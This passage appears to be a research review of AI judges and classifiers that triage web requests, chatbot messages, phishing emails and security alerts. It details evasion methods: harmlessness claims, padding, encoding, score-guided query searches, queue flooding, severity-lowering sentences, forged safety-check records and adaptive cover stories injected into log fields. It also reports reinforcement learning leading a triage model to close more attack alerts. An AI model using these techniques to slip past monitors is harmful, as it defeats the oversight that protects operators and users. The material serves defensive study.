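- **Encoding:** character codes replace the ordinary characters, and the server turns them back.
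- **Padding:** about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters come first.

With thresholds set for a 5% budget on clean traffic, the fast tiers escalated these percentages of the attacks:

| Fast tier | Clean | Claim | Instruction | Claim in value | Encoding | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Clef | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Clef-flash (smaller Clef) | 72 | 72 | 79 | 76 | 55 | 77 |
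| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 23 | 61 | 24 | 76 | 84 |
| ModernBERT (best run) | 93 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 43 |
| n-gram model | 58 | 91 | 98 | 88 | 57 | 15 |
| Rule set, 2026 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 91 | 95 |
| Rule set, 2021 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| Anomaly detector | 53 | 53 | 53 | 75 | 53 | 100 |

At the same thresholds, they escalated these percentages of the harmless requests:

| Fast tier | Clean | Claim | Instruction | Claim in value | Encoding | Padding |
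|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 5 | 5 | 100 | 18 | 10 | 43 |
| Clef | 4 | 25 | 99 | 91 | 7 | 97 |
| Clef-flash (smaller Clef) | 5 | 7 | 24 | 9 | 10 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 29 |
| ModernBERT (best run) | 5 | 56 | 77 | 54 | 80 | 50 |
| n-gram model | 5 | 59 | 90 | 58 | 8 | 0 |
| Rule set, 2026 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rule set, 2021 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Anomaly detector | 3 | 3 | 3 | 75 | 3 | 100 |

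Qwen2.5-7B is easy to evade. A claim that the request is harmless reduces the share of attacks the model escalates from 88% to 23%, and the share of harmless requests it escalates from 4% to zero. The queue therefore gets shorter during a successful attack, and an operator who watched only its length might mistake this for an improvement.

Clef has the opposite weakness. When requests are padded, it escalates 100% of attacks, up from 98%, but also 97% of harmless requests, up from 4%. Padding therefore does not help an attacker evade Clef, but it makes Clef's verdict almost useless for distinguishing attacks from harmless requests. A test that used only attacks would show padding as a slight improvement.

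ModernBERT has both weaknesses. Padding can push the attack past the part of the request that the model reads, and the model then escalates 43% of attacks and 50% of harmless requests.

Every edit affects at least one system. Jev's rates do not change when a parameter is added that labels the request harmless, and encoding moves Clef's rates by no more than four points. The rule sets are the steadiest, with neither rate moving by more than four points under any edit. They match fixed patterns and mostly ignore additional text. However, they have lower coverage. The 2026 rule set escalated only 66% of the recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev.

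Jev and Clef escalate nearly every harmless request that contains an instruction to the classifier. They seem to treat the instruction as a sign of an attack, which is reasonable. Such text is fairly easy to recognise, so an operator can block it before it reaches the fast tier. Padding is harder to block, because a length limit that stopped the padded requests would also refuse 7% of the distinct requests in the original recording.

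### A search guided by the model's score

Testing with fixed edits underestimates what an attacker who can query the model can do. Jev and Clef are public services that return a probability, so anyone can try a change, see whether the probability falls and build on the changes that work. The researchers automated this with a search that kept the five lowest-scoring versions of an attack, made one or two more edits to one of them, and repeated the process until a version fell below the 5% threshold or the queries ran out. They used kinds of edits that should leave the attack working.

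Within 300 queries, the search got 43 of 99 attacks past Jev. But Jev does not always give the same answer to the same request. When the researchers submitted each of the 43 successful requests five more times, Jev escalated 60% of these resubmissions. Only 18 of the requests stayed below the threshold in most of the five answers, and 4 did in all five.

The search causes much of this drop. It stops at the first answer below the threshold, so it tends to select requests that scored low by chance. The requests it found scored between 0.16 and 0.22, just under the threshold. If the attacker sent each of the 43 requests once, about 17 would get through on average, or 17% of the original 99.

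Jev's variation protects the operator only if the slow tier acts on the requests it receives. Suppose Jev escalates a request 60% of the time and its answers are independent. An attacker who sends three copies has a 78% chance of getting at least one past Jev, but also a 94% chance that at least one reaches the slow tier. The attacker takes a real risk if the slow tier is a program that responds within seconds, but if the escalated copy waits for hours in a human queue, the attack may be over before anyone reads it.

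The search got 26% of 72 attacks past Clef within 150 queries, and all of those got past on every repeated call because Clef gave identical answers each time. With the same attacks and number of queries, it got 28% past Jev. The two models would look about equal in a test that sent each request only once, but an attacker can rely on a request that has passed Clef. Clef-flash and Qwen2.5-7B were far weaker. Every attack they had originally escalated got past them, after a median of seven queries.

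Requests that evaded one model rarely evaded another. Only 5% of those that evaded Jev also evaded Clef, so running both might stop many attacks tuned against one. But the two would have to share the benign budget, and the study did not test them together. *JevAdvBench* (2026), which attacked Jev on more general decisions, also found that acting only on confident answers did not prevent wrong automated decisions.

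Smaller budgets make the search easier because the operator has to raise the threshold to escalate fewer harmless requests, and an attack's score then doesn't have to drop as far to get below it. The table includes only attacks that the model escalated before the search.

| Benign budget | Attacks that got past Jev | Attacks that got past Clef |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% of 99 | 26% of 72 |
| 1% | 71% of 98 | 75% of 68 |
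| 0.1% | 100% of 89 | 97% of 60 |

Some of Jev's extra losses may again come from lucky answers, because the repeated calls covered the requests that passed at the 5% budget. Clef's results do not have this problem, and they worsen just as much.

With a 0.1% budget, Jev still escalates 82% to 97% of each held-out family when attackers do not search for evasions, which looks tolerable. Clef does somewhat worse, at 68% to 91%. A budget this small offers almost no protection against an attacker who can query the model a few hundred times, though operators with few reviewers will be drawn to it. Hiding the model's probability or limiting queries might help more than adjusting the threshold.

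### Filling the slow tier

An attacker who prefers to flood the slow tier needs to know only how often the fast tier escalates a given kind of request. If the slow tier can examine ten requests per second, then

requests needed per second = 10 / escalation rate.

The slow tier can handle 10 requests per second, so ordinary traffic with a 5% escalation rate fills it at 10/0.05, or 200 requests per second. From the recorded traffic, Kisielewicz and colleagues also collected 503 harmless requests that resemble attacks, for example because a tracking script sends punctuation common in attack strings. Clef escalated 8.2% of these, so 10/0.082, or about 122 such requests per second, would fill the slow tier. An attacker who pads requests can fill it with far fewer.

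| Harmless requests sent | Clef | Jev | n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 per second | 200 per second | 200 per second |
| Attack-like | 122 per second | 99 per second | 30 per second |
| Padded | 10 per second | 23 per second | At least 200 per second |

Padding reduces the traffic needed to flood Clef's slow tier by a factor of about 20. The n-gram model has the reverse problem, since padded requests hardly affect it but attack-like ones easily fill its queue.

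These figures assume that the slow tier has no other load. A site with ten million requests a day receives about 116 per second on average. At a 5% escalation rate, 5.8 of those go to the slow tier, leaving room for 4.2 more of the ten it can handle each second. An attacker could then fill the slow tier with about 4.3 padded requests per second against Clef, or 9.8 against Jev, which one home computer could send. If the slow tier were a single analyst who needed ten minutes per request, about six padded requests an hour would occupy them fully.

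An attacker can avoid padding by testing attack-like requests on a public model and keeping those it escalates. Jev escalated 51 of the 503 requests. Clef escalated 49% of those 51 but only about 8% of the whole set, so a selection made on one public model also works fairly well on another. The selection gave little advantage against ModernBERT, which escalated 14% to 33% of the selected requests and 15% to 23% of the whole set. An operator who trains a private detector therefore gets some protection from this kind of flooding, but risks confident misses on new attack families.

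A possible compromise is to have the rule set screen all traffic and pass only the highest-scoring 20% to Jev. At an overall budget of 5%, this combination escalated at least 89% of every held-out family. It might also resist padding, because padding barely changes the rule set's scores, but these results cover only unedited requests. On the recent exploits, the combination escalated 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It did worst on exploits that bypass a login, escalating 29% of them, because such requests often contain nothing a fixed pattern could match.

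A queue can also fill without any attacker. Among 21 websites with at least 50 harmless test requests each, Jev escalated none of the requests for 11 sites but 88% of those for another site. That site's own software kept sending a request with a stray pair of brackets. The researchers therefore recommend a separate budget for each service, which would also stop a flood aimed at one service from using up the examinations meant for the others.

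## AI judges with a human-review band

Jev escalated nearly all the web attacks in Kisielewicz and colleagues' study unless an attacker searched for weaknesses. It can also judge whether a message to a chatbot is safe to answer, using a policy published by its developer, TypeSafe, that includes a verdict for doubtful cases. Li and colleagues used this policy to trace how an attack changes the verdict on a request, and whether a person would still see the request.

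The study compared Jev with seven other systems. Five were general language models prompted to act as judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the open-weight model GLM. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, are Meta's safety-filtering classifiers. The four tasks were moderating requests to a chatbot, spotting instructions hidden in a tool's output, choosing between two actions, and detecting phishing emails. The study used fifty attack variants, and most tests had 100 cases per condition.

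Li and colleagues also resubmitted unaltered cases to see how often verdicts change by chance. Jev's verdict changed on 1% of repeated moderation requests, while the language models' verdicts changed on 5% to 9%. A small attack effect is therefore less likely to be due to chance for Jev than for the language models.

### The review band and the confidence gate

The policy applies to the moderation task. Jev answers four yes/no questions about a message: whether it tries to override the chatbot's instructions, seeks help with violence or crime, asks for a medical decision, or suggests that the sender may harm themselves. It also rates the severity of the possible harm from 0 to 3. For the first two hazards, the rules are:

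- Block the message if the probability of a hazard is at least 0.70.
- Send it to review if the highest probability is at least 0.35 but below 0.70.
- Block it instead of reviewing it if the severity is at least 2.
- Otherwise, let it pass.

Blocking a message counts as a confirmation, passing it as a rejection, and sending it to review as an escalation. A message with a hazard probability of 0.5 goes to review if its severity is 1.5, but the policy blocks it if its severity is 2.3. A message with a probability of 0.2 passes regardless of severity, because the severity rule applies only to messages that would otherwise go to review. The policy never blocks medical questions directly, and it can send messages that show signs of self-harm to a support service.

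The review band is rather narrow by the standards of Chow's rule. If we ignore the severity rating, a lower threshold of 0.35 is optimal only if a review costs 35% as much as a miss. With the costs in the earlier example, the optimal lower threshold would be 0.01.

The confidence gate is a separate rule. Li and colleagues assume that the operator sends a verdict to a person whenever Jev's confidence in its severity rating is below 0.7. That confidence is high when nearly all the probability falls on one severity level. A message can therefore pass the four hazard questions easily and still go to a reviewer because the probability is spread over several levels.

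### Nineteen loosened verdicts

The most effective attack on the moderation task tries to lower the severity rating. It leaves the harmful request intact and adds a sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing, for a training slide. With that sentence added, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had flagged before, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54%. The GLM judges passed 15% to 28%, and Jev passed 9%.

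Without an attack, Jev flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests, meaning it did not let them pass. The attack made 19 of those 79 verdicts more lenient.

| Result of the attack | Requests | Severity confidence of at least 0.7 | Does a person see the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict not loosened | 60 | – | As before |
| From block to review | 12 | 1 | Yes |
| To pass | 7 | 0 | Only with the confidence gate |

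The gate sends all seven passes to a reviewer, so none of the 79 is lost at this stage. Without it, sensitivity with escalation falls from 79% to 72%. The one loosened request with high confidence was already going to review, although the reviewer would not be told that Jev would have blocked the original version.

The confidence was probably low because the attack only partly worked. In a follow-up test, asking for a general explanation without mentioning a training slide lowered Jev's mean severity rating from 2.53 to 2.23, just above the threshold of 2. When an attack pushes a rating from one level towards another, the probability is often split between them, which lowers the confidence. A stronger attack might move nearly all the probability to "no harm", which would raise the confidence again. Li and colleagues warn that a slightly stronger sentence could remove Jev's margin, but they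 do not say what would happen to its confidence.

Seven cases are also too few to rule out a substantial share of confident misses. If 40% of all such passes were confident, a sample of seven would still contain none about 3% of the time. The result shows little more than that the gate would have caught this attack on this version of Jev.

Treating the result as a success for the gate has two further problems. First, Li and colleagues do not report how many harmless requests have a severity confidence below 0.7. A gate that escalated half of them would also have caught the seven passes, but it would have sent reviewers far too many requests to handle. Second, the seven passes may not all be mistakes. The altered message asks why someone would do something, not how, and the answer could be harmless. A reviewer would have to guess whether the chatbot would give only the reasons or also describe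 the method.

### Flooding the reviewers

Li and colleagues also tried to fill the review queue. They added a sentence to harmless requests, saying that the wording might sound alarming but the request was legitimate. The GLM judges flagged 19% to 31% of the harmless requests with this sentence, up from 9% to 12% without it. The rates for Jev and the two GPT judges changed no more than they might have by chance.

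These rates count both reviews and blocks, so some of the extra flags may be false confirmations that take up no reviewer's time. The rates are therefore an upper limit on how much the attack adds to the review queue.

Jev's resistance is less impressive given that it flagged 27% of the harmless requests in their original form, compared with 15% to 17% for the GPT judges. To get 100 harmless requests flagged, an attacker would have to send a GLM judge about 320 to 530 altered requests, but could send Jev about 370 unaltered ones.

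The 27% is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests come from JailbreakBench, a public test set in which they are written to resemble harmful ones. This matters for estimating the daily workload, but a flooder can choose to send such requests. As with the attack-like web requests, the operator can't block them all.

### Phishing emails and two verdicts

The phishing task has no review band, so each judge must call every email "phishing" or "legitimate". Li and colleagues count an email as flagged if the probability of phishing is at least 0.5. Jev flagged 62% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. The GPT judges did about as well, while the GLM judges flagged 77% to 81% of the phishing emails with almost no false alarms.

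Jev was also easier to fool here. An attacker who added a forged record of a safety check got 19% of the flagged emails through. A forged verdict from an earlier filter got 24% through, and the two together got 29%. That 29% is about 18 of 62 emails, and missing them would lower Jev's sensitivity from 62% to 44%. Records that claimed an administrator's approval had little effect. On the moderation task, none of the forged records got a request past Jev.

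The comparison between moderation and phishing can't isolate the effect of the missing third verdict, because the two tasks use different texts and different questions. Li and colleagues suggest that moderation gives Jev a clear rule to check, while phishing requires it to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. Jev did well on another task with only two verdicts, finding 97% of the instructions hidden in tool output without a false alarm. Two of the forgeries that failed on moderation raised the probability that Jev gave to an attempted jailbreak, so the review band was not what stopped them.

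A fair test would apply both policies to the same emails. Jev's confidence on a question with two options is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the larger of the two probabilities. A confidence gate at 0.7 would therefore escalate every email with a phishing probability between 0.15 and 0.85. Researchers could apply this rule to Jev's existing answers and count how many of the 18 lost emails, and how many legitimate emails, would go to a person. These counts would show whether the forgeries produce low-confidence or high-confidence answers, which is currently unknown.

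### Confidence as a trigger

Other attacks on Jev suggest that a confidence gate often fails. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same generation of Jev on 1,440 artificial browser tasks. Each page contained some figures, a comment from an outsider and a few buttons, and Jev had to press the button with the right answer. The attacker could write only the comment, which either stated a false answer or misinterpreted the figures.

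Suppose that the operator escalates every decision to which Jev gives a probability below 0.8. The published counts imply these results:

| Comment on the page | Decisions escalated | Wrong decisions escalated | Wrong share of the decisions not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 189 (13%) | 66 of 75 | 0.7% |
| False answer | 516 (36%) | 214 of 910 | 75% |
| False interpretation | 740 (51%) | 327 of 913 | 84% |

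On clean pages, the gate catches 88% of the mistakes. Under attack it escalates many more decisions, but most of them don't need review. With a false answer on the page, 41% of the escalated decisions were mistakes, compared with 75% of those that Jev carried out. The operator would have caught more mistakes by reviewing the same number of decisions chosen at random.

Raising the threshold to 0.95 helps only by reducing the number of mistakes carried out, from 696 to 464 for false answers and from 586 to 317 for false interpretations. But the operator must review two thirds to three quarters of the attacked decisions and a quarter of the clean ones, and over 90% of the attacked decisions that are not reviewed are still wrong.

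*JevAdvBench* found a less extreme version of the same problem with twelve kinds of attack on a wider range of questions. Of every 1,000 decisions that a service would have made automatically before the attack, a threshold of 0.8 sends 413 to a person, and about 138 of the remaining 587 are wrong. The benchmark's threat model lists lengthening the review queue as a separate aim from causing wrong verdicts, since lowering Jev's confidence in a correct answer is enough to create work for reviewers.

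This seems to conflict with the seven low-confidence passes, possibly because the attacks differ. The severity attack is meant to make a harmful request look milder, and may leave Jev halfway between two ratings. A false fact can lead directly to a different answer, which then looks as well supported as the original. Nobody has tested this explanation, and browser tasks are far from security triage. Still, they show that the reassuring result from seven cases does not extend to attacks in general.

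*One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) found a similar weakness in smaller, open-weight models. The study used seven models to allow or block messages and actions by AI agents, and examined 1,410 decisions that an attack had reversed on public collections of messages. The models' probabilities were on average 0.149 away from the 0.5 boundary before the attack and 0.151 away after it. A reviewer who saw only the model's probability would have no reason to suspect the altered messages.

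They then escalated the least confident decisions, using thresholds set on clean messages. Without escalation, 60.1% of the messages that the models should have blocked got through under attack. A threshold that escalated 10% of clean messages lowered this to 53.8%. Choosing messages at random would have lowered it to about 54.3%, so selecting by confidence added almost nothing. The 10% threshold also escalated a slightly smaller share of attacked messages than of clean ones, so the length of the queue would not have revealed the attack. Escalating nearly half of all attacked messages lowered the figure to 25.3%, compared with about 32% for a random choice.

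These models' accuracy on clean messages ranged from 36% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%, and their confidence may be uninformative even without an attacker. Jev's performance on clean browser pages makes a much better case for confidence-based escalation, so Jev's failure under attack is more worrying.

If a slower model is available, it may be better to use it for every case than to guess which cases need it. *Too Fast to Doubt?* compares two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 96 attacked inputs. The version that answers immediately got 38.5% right, while the version that reasons briefly first got 95.8% right. Average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. However, reasoning does not always solve the problem. In the moderation study, the two GPT judges took about four seconds per request and still let through over half of the harmful requests they had flagged.

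### Consistency as a trigger

A system can change the input slightly and see whether the model's answer changes, instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) tested several such checks on Laya, the small open decision model that performed poorly on web requests. Language models produced both the 566 texts and the correct labels. The main tests of the checks used a version of Laya that Khan and Akhil P had trained further.

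That version was very confident when fooled. On one group of injected instructions, the median probability it gave to the attacker's answer was 0.97. Khan and Akhil P compared low confidence with three consistency checks:

- **Option order:** reverse the list of possible answers and see whether the verdict changes.
- **Option names:** delete any mention of the possible answers from the text and measure how far the probabilities move.
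- **Single sentences:** remove one sentence at a time and record the largest change.

The experiment mixed clean and attacked texts and withheld the 20% that each signal ranked most suspicious. When the model answered everything, 67.7% of its answers were correct. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracies.

| Signal | Accuracy on the remaining 80% | Wrong answers withheld per 1,000 texts | Right answers withheld per 1,000 texts |
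|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 67.9% | 66 | 134 |
| Option order | 73.1% | 108 | 92 |
| Low confidence | 73.4% | 110 | 90 |
| Option names | 79.5% | 159 | 41 |

A random choice would withhold about 65 wrong answers, so removing single sentences is useless for this purpose. A perfect signal would withhold 200 and raise accuracy to 84.6%. Deleting the option names achieves most of that improvement. But nearly all the inputs in this mixture were attacks, and in ordinary traffic a much larger share of the review queue would be false alarms.

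The best signal also depends on the attack. Khan and Akhil P measured how often each signal ranks a successfully attacked text as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. For attacks that add sentences to the text, the name check, which deletes the option names, scored 0.95 and low confidence scored 0.69. For invisible characters, look-alike letters and long irrelevant passages, the name check scored 0.46 and low confidence 0.84. No signal did well on both kinds of attack. The difference makes sense because the name check removes the words that most injected sentences depend on, while damaged text contains no such words and tends to leave the model unsure.

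An operator could escalate a text if either signal is high, but texts flagged by the two signals would compete for the same reviewers' time. On web requests, this competition made one combination of triggers perform worse than a single trigger. Khan and Akhil P scored each signal only on its own, so it is unclear whether combining them would help here.

The thresholds didn't transfer well to new material either. Khan and Akhil P set each one to give a 5% false alarm rate on familiar types of text, then applied it to other languages and an unfamiliar list of answers. The rate rose to 8% for the name check, 15% for low confidence and 18% for the option-order check. With 10,000 harmless cases a day, that would mean 800 to 1,800 escalations instead of the planned 500, even without an attack.

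Azizi and colleagues had more success with a check that asks the same question twice, with different names for the options, and blocks the action if the answers disagree. They compared it with a single question whose threshold they adjusted to block as many permitted actions. Across 18 combinations of model and policy, the double question let through fewer prohibited actions in 10, as many in 6 and more in 2. This comparison is fairer than most because it accounts for the permitted actions the check blocks. But the system blocked every action on which the answers disagreed, so the test didn't measure how well a human reviewer would decide those cases.

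An attacker who knows which signal triggers a review can also try to avoid that signal. Khan and Akhil P tested their checks only against fixed attacks. In another experiment, they inserted text that described the attacker's preferred answer without naming it, and this attack succeeded on 16.6% of the texts that the model had classified correctly. The name check would presumably miss many of these attacks because they contain no name to delete.

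Human review of a random sample of passed cases also helps, because an attacker can't avoid being sampled by changing the wording. A 1% sample has a 1% chance of catching any single attack but about a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. It can therefore reveal a repeated attack that makes the AI judge answer confidently, although most of the attacked cases will already have gone through.

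## Security-alert triage in a simulated organisation

An AI judge that reads a single message has one chance to catch an attack. An intrusion into an organisation usually leaves traces in several logs, so a triage system may raise several alerts about it and can get some of them wrong without missing the attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tracked simulated attacks from the first log entries towards the analysts' queue and counted how many never reached it.

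### From log entries to alerts

The simulator imitates an organisation of 200 people and is modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. It produces about 415,000 log entries a day from 35 sources. It simulates 26 types of attack, including stolen accounts and insiders who use emergency access when there is no emergency. It also generates harmless activity that looks like an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers fixing urgent faults.

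Detectors turn suspicious log entries into signals. A second stage, called fusion, combines the signals about each person, device or service into a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score is *r* and a new signal has weight *w*, the new score is

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the score from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Rules that fire often get less weight, and old risk halves every six hours. A score of 0.7 or more triggers an alert if at least two signals support it or one signal is strong.

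Canale scores each detection method by the share of attacks it finds before its false alerts exceed ten a day. This limit greatly changes the ranking. Simple signatures find 73% of attacks but raise 4,640 false alerts a day, and they find none within the limit. The best fusion method finds 71% within it. When the organisation and its traffic grow tenfold, one of the fusion methods falls from 62% to 32%, because far more harmless activity can trigger false alerts while the limit stays at ten a day.

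The limit is less strict than it sounds because it counts only false alerts, so analysts may still have over a hundred genuine ones to read each day. Canale also sets each method's cut-off using the correct labels, which a real operator would not have. With cut-offs fixed in advance, the better fusion methods exceeded ten false alerts a day in two to four of seven test runs.

### Doubt goes to an analyst

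A language model then reads each alert, up to 25 of the log entries behind it, and background such as a person's role and usual working hours. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score. The system closes the alert only if the label is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7. It sends all other alerts to an analyst.

Escalation is therefore the default, and the model has to make a case for rejecting an alert. Even a "malicious" verdict goes to an analyst, so the system never confirms anything itself. Canale's detection rates are therefore all sensitivity with escalation, and count an attack as found if at least one alert about it reaches an analyst.

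Canale tested two of Google's models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, over two simulated days. After a half-day warm-up, fusion had detected 39 of 73 attacks.

| Triage | Alerts showing an attack that reach analysts | False alerts that reach analysts | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 59 of 59 | 49 of 49 | 0 of 39 |
| Flash-lite | 28 (47%) | 4 (8%) | 17 (44%) |
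| Flash-lite, stricter rule | 42 (71%) | 11 (22%) | 11 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 38 (64%) | 5 (10%) | 12 (31%) |

Both models remove about 90% of the false alerts, but they also lose 31% to 44% of the attacks that fusion had detected. A tenth of the fields an attacker could write to contained instructions to the model, which could have affected these results, though a separate test suggests that such instructions made little difference.

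An attack is lost only when the model closes every alert about it. Suppose a stolen account raises one alert about its owner and another about a program the thief started. If the model closes the first but escalates the second, an analyst can still find the attack. Flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack (53%) but lost 44% of the attacks.

The stricter rule, which Canale calls a harness, lets the model close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk score is below 0.9. With flash-lite, this prevents six missed attacks but sends analysts seven more false alerts and 14 more genuine ones. The reduction in misses far outweighs the extra reviews at the earlier penalties of 100 for a miss and 1 for a review.

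If missing an attack is as bad as doing 100 extra reviews, though, it would be better still not to use a model at all. Flash-lite spares analysts 76 reviews but misses 17 attacks, which is as bad as 1,700 extra reviews. This result depends on the simulator's very high rate of about 49 attacks a day. If attacks became rarer and false alerts stayed the same, flash-lite would start to be worth using at a little over one attack a day. If missing an attack were as bad as 10,000 extra reviews, flash-lite would be worth using only when attacks came less than once every two or three months.

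Canale also simulated a full ternary policy, in which a "malicious" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8 isolates the affected account or machine immediately. This policy contained 17 attacks, typically within 9 minutes, and left analysts with 6 reviews a day. When analysts reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, typically within 29 minutes, but had to do 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day targeted harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an incident.

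### When the model does not doubt

Escalation by default works only if the model expresses doubt when its evidence is weak. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded logs that included a multi-stage attack. It compared five common methods in which a language model searches the logs and then dismisses or escalates an alert. Each method dismissed at least 40.4% of the alerts caused by the attack, even though nobody had altered the logs to mislead the model.

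The models often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though they may only have looked in the wrong place. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Its published scores imply that it escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

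That improvement seems to have very little downside, but the test set makes it hard to judge. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so an operator who escalated only the alerts from those rules would have missed five attack alerts and escalated nothing harmless. Demanding more evidence could have a much greater downside where harmless and malicious alerts look alike.

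### Fixed text and cover stories

An attacker writes some of the text the model reads, such as program names or the reason given for emergency access. Canale first added fixed instructions to these fields and compared each case with the same case without them. Even when every field the attacker could write contained instructions, flash-lite closed only one case because of them, and it did not close three that it otherwise would have. Gemini 4 closed none because of them and labelled some of the altered cases malicious.

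Experiment G11 used an adaptive attacker, a language model that wrote text for the fields the attacker controls, received the verdict and tried again. It attacked only the cases that the triage model had not closed before any text was added.

| Triage model | Closed without added text | Cases attacked | Closed after 1 attempt | After 4 | After 8 | Stricter rule, after 4 | Stricter rule, after 8 |
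|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 27 | 22% | 37% | 56% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 24 | 17% | 17% | – | 8% | – |

The successful texts gave a false, innocent reason for the activity. Telling the model to treat every field as data does not help much against them, because a false explanation is also data. The stricter rule roughly halves the attacker's success rate. For Gemini 4, the percentages represent only four cases without the rule and two with it.

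Real attackers would usually have a harder time, because they rarely see the verdict and most of the attempts made the model answer "malicious", which sends the alert to an analyst. It is also unclear whether adding a story to every attack would help them overall, because Flash-lite closed 19 cases with no added text, and a clumsy story might have made it escalate some of those.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that some fixed attack texts can be very effective against an older model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They wrote synthetic logs, added four kinds of misleading text, and asked the model to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Each test included 120 malicious logs. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

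| Defence | Average, all tasks and attacks | Average, labels only | False claim of authority, labels | Forged end of the log, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 21% | 68% | 96% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 8% | 15% | 75% |
| Also remove suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 11% | 22% | 27% |
| Mark fields and allow only fixed answers | 11.8% | 12% | 33% | 38% |

The overall average falls by more than half, but the results behind it vary widely. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions and orders disguised as encoded text lower the average because they never changed a label and rarely worked elsewhere. For labels, just marking the fields as untrusted worked best. With restricted answers, false claims of authority succeeded more than twice as often as with marking alone.

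This study doesn't test escalation. The permitted labels were "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious" (though the paper elsewhere describes the choice as binary), and none of them sends a case to a person. An operator could escalate everything labelled "suspicious", but that would probably have caught few malicious logs. Fewer than 8% of them were downgraded to "suspicious" in any labelling test, while false authority claims alone got up to 68% labelled "benign".

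Even when a case is escalated, an analyst who relies on the summary might clear a real attack. In the worst test, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or accepted the false verdict, though none used the explicit label "benign".

### A model that is always 90% confident

The stricter rule in Canale's pipeline depends partly on the model's stated confidence. Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage on the organisation's own computers. Every training example listed a confidence of 0.9, so the model learned to give 0.9 with every answer.

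No confidence threshold can separate the model's good answers from its bad ones, because every "benign" verdict passes at 0.9 and none passes at 0.91. Only the limit on the risk score still has any effect. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model gives to its verdict, after checking it against known cases, but did not test this. An attacker might still defeat this method, since the attacks on Jev often produced wrong answers with high probabilities.

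Training can also make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale trained some versions further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For an alert with probability *p* of being an attack, the expected rewards, apart from some points for citing evidence, are:

- "Benign": 1 − 2*p*
- "Needs review": 0.5*p*
- "Malicious": 1.5*p* − 0.5

"Benign" has the highest expected score when *p* is below 0.4, and "malicious" does when *p* is above 0.5. The model should therefore ask for review only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5. With the loss values used earlier in Chow's rule, the review range was 0.01 to 0.9.

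Canale then tested these models on 83 alerts about types of attack that were missing from their training. The version trained only on examples closed 36% of them. All six versions trained with reinforcement learning closed more, between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not confirm it. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five lowered the share wrongly closed from 57% to 43% in one run, but in another the share rose from 68% to 70%.

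One reason may be that the training method compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales their rewards. If the eight answers contain only "benign" and "needs review", the size of the penalty cancels out. A second pass through the training examples worked much better than any change to the reward, and reduced wrongful closures to 13%.

### A policy before the model

Canale's recommended pipeline sends rare and severe signals straight to analysts, along with any alert that has a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model handles only the remaining alerts, and can close one only with a confidence of at least 0.9. Fixed rules set the risk score, so persuading the model does not lower it.

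Placing the policy before the model does not change any verdict, because the stricter rule would have stopped the model from closing high-risk alerts anyway. It cuts calls to the model by 19%, and analysts get the most urgent alerts without waiting for the model.

Over three two-day simulations, the pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks, or 61%. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts, and only 25 detections depended on them.

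| Model at the end of the pipeline | False alerts per day | Attacks lost, of the 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass through the examples | 2.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass and reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, two passes | 10.2 | 0 |

With Gemini 4, the pipeline keeps all the attacks it detected and has 5.8 false alerts a day. In the conclusion, Canale credits the policy for this result, but another experiment in the study suggests that the policy plays a smaller part. When Gemini 4 judged every alert in the same pipeline without the policy or the stricter rule, it lost only about four of the 127 attacks, and false alerts fell to 3.3 a day.

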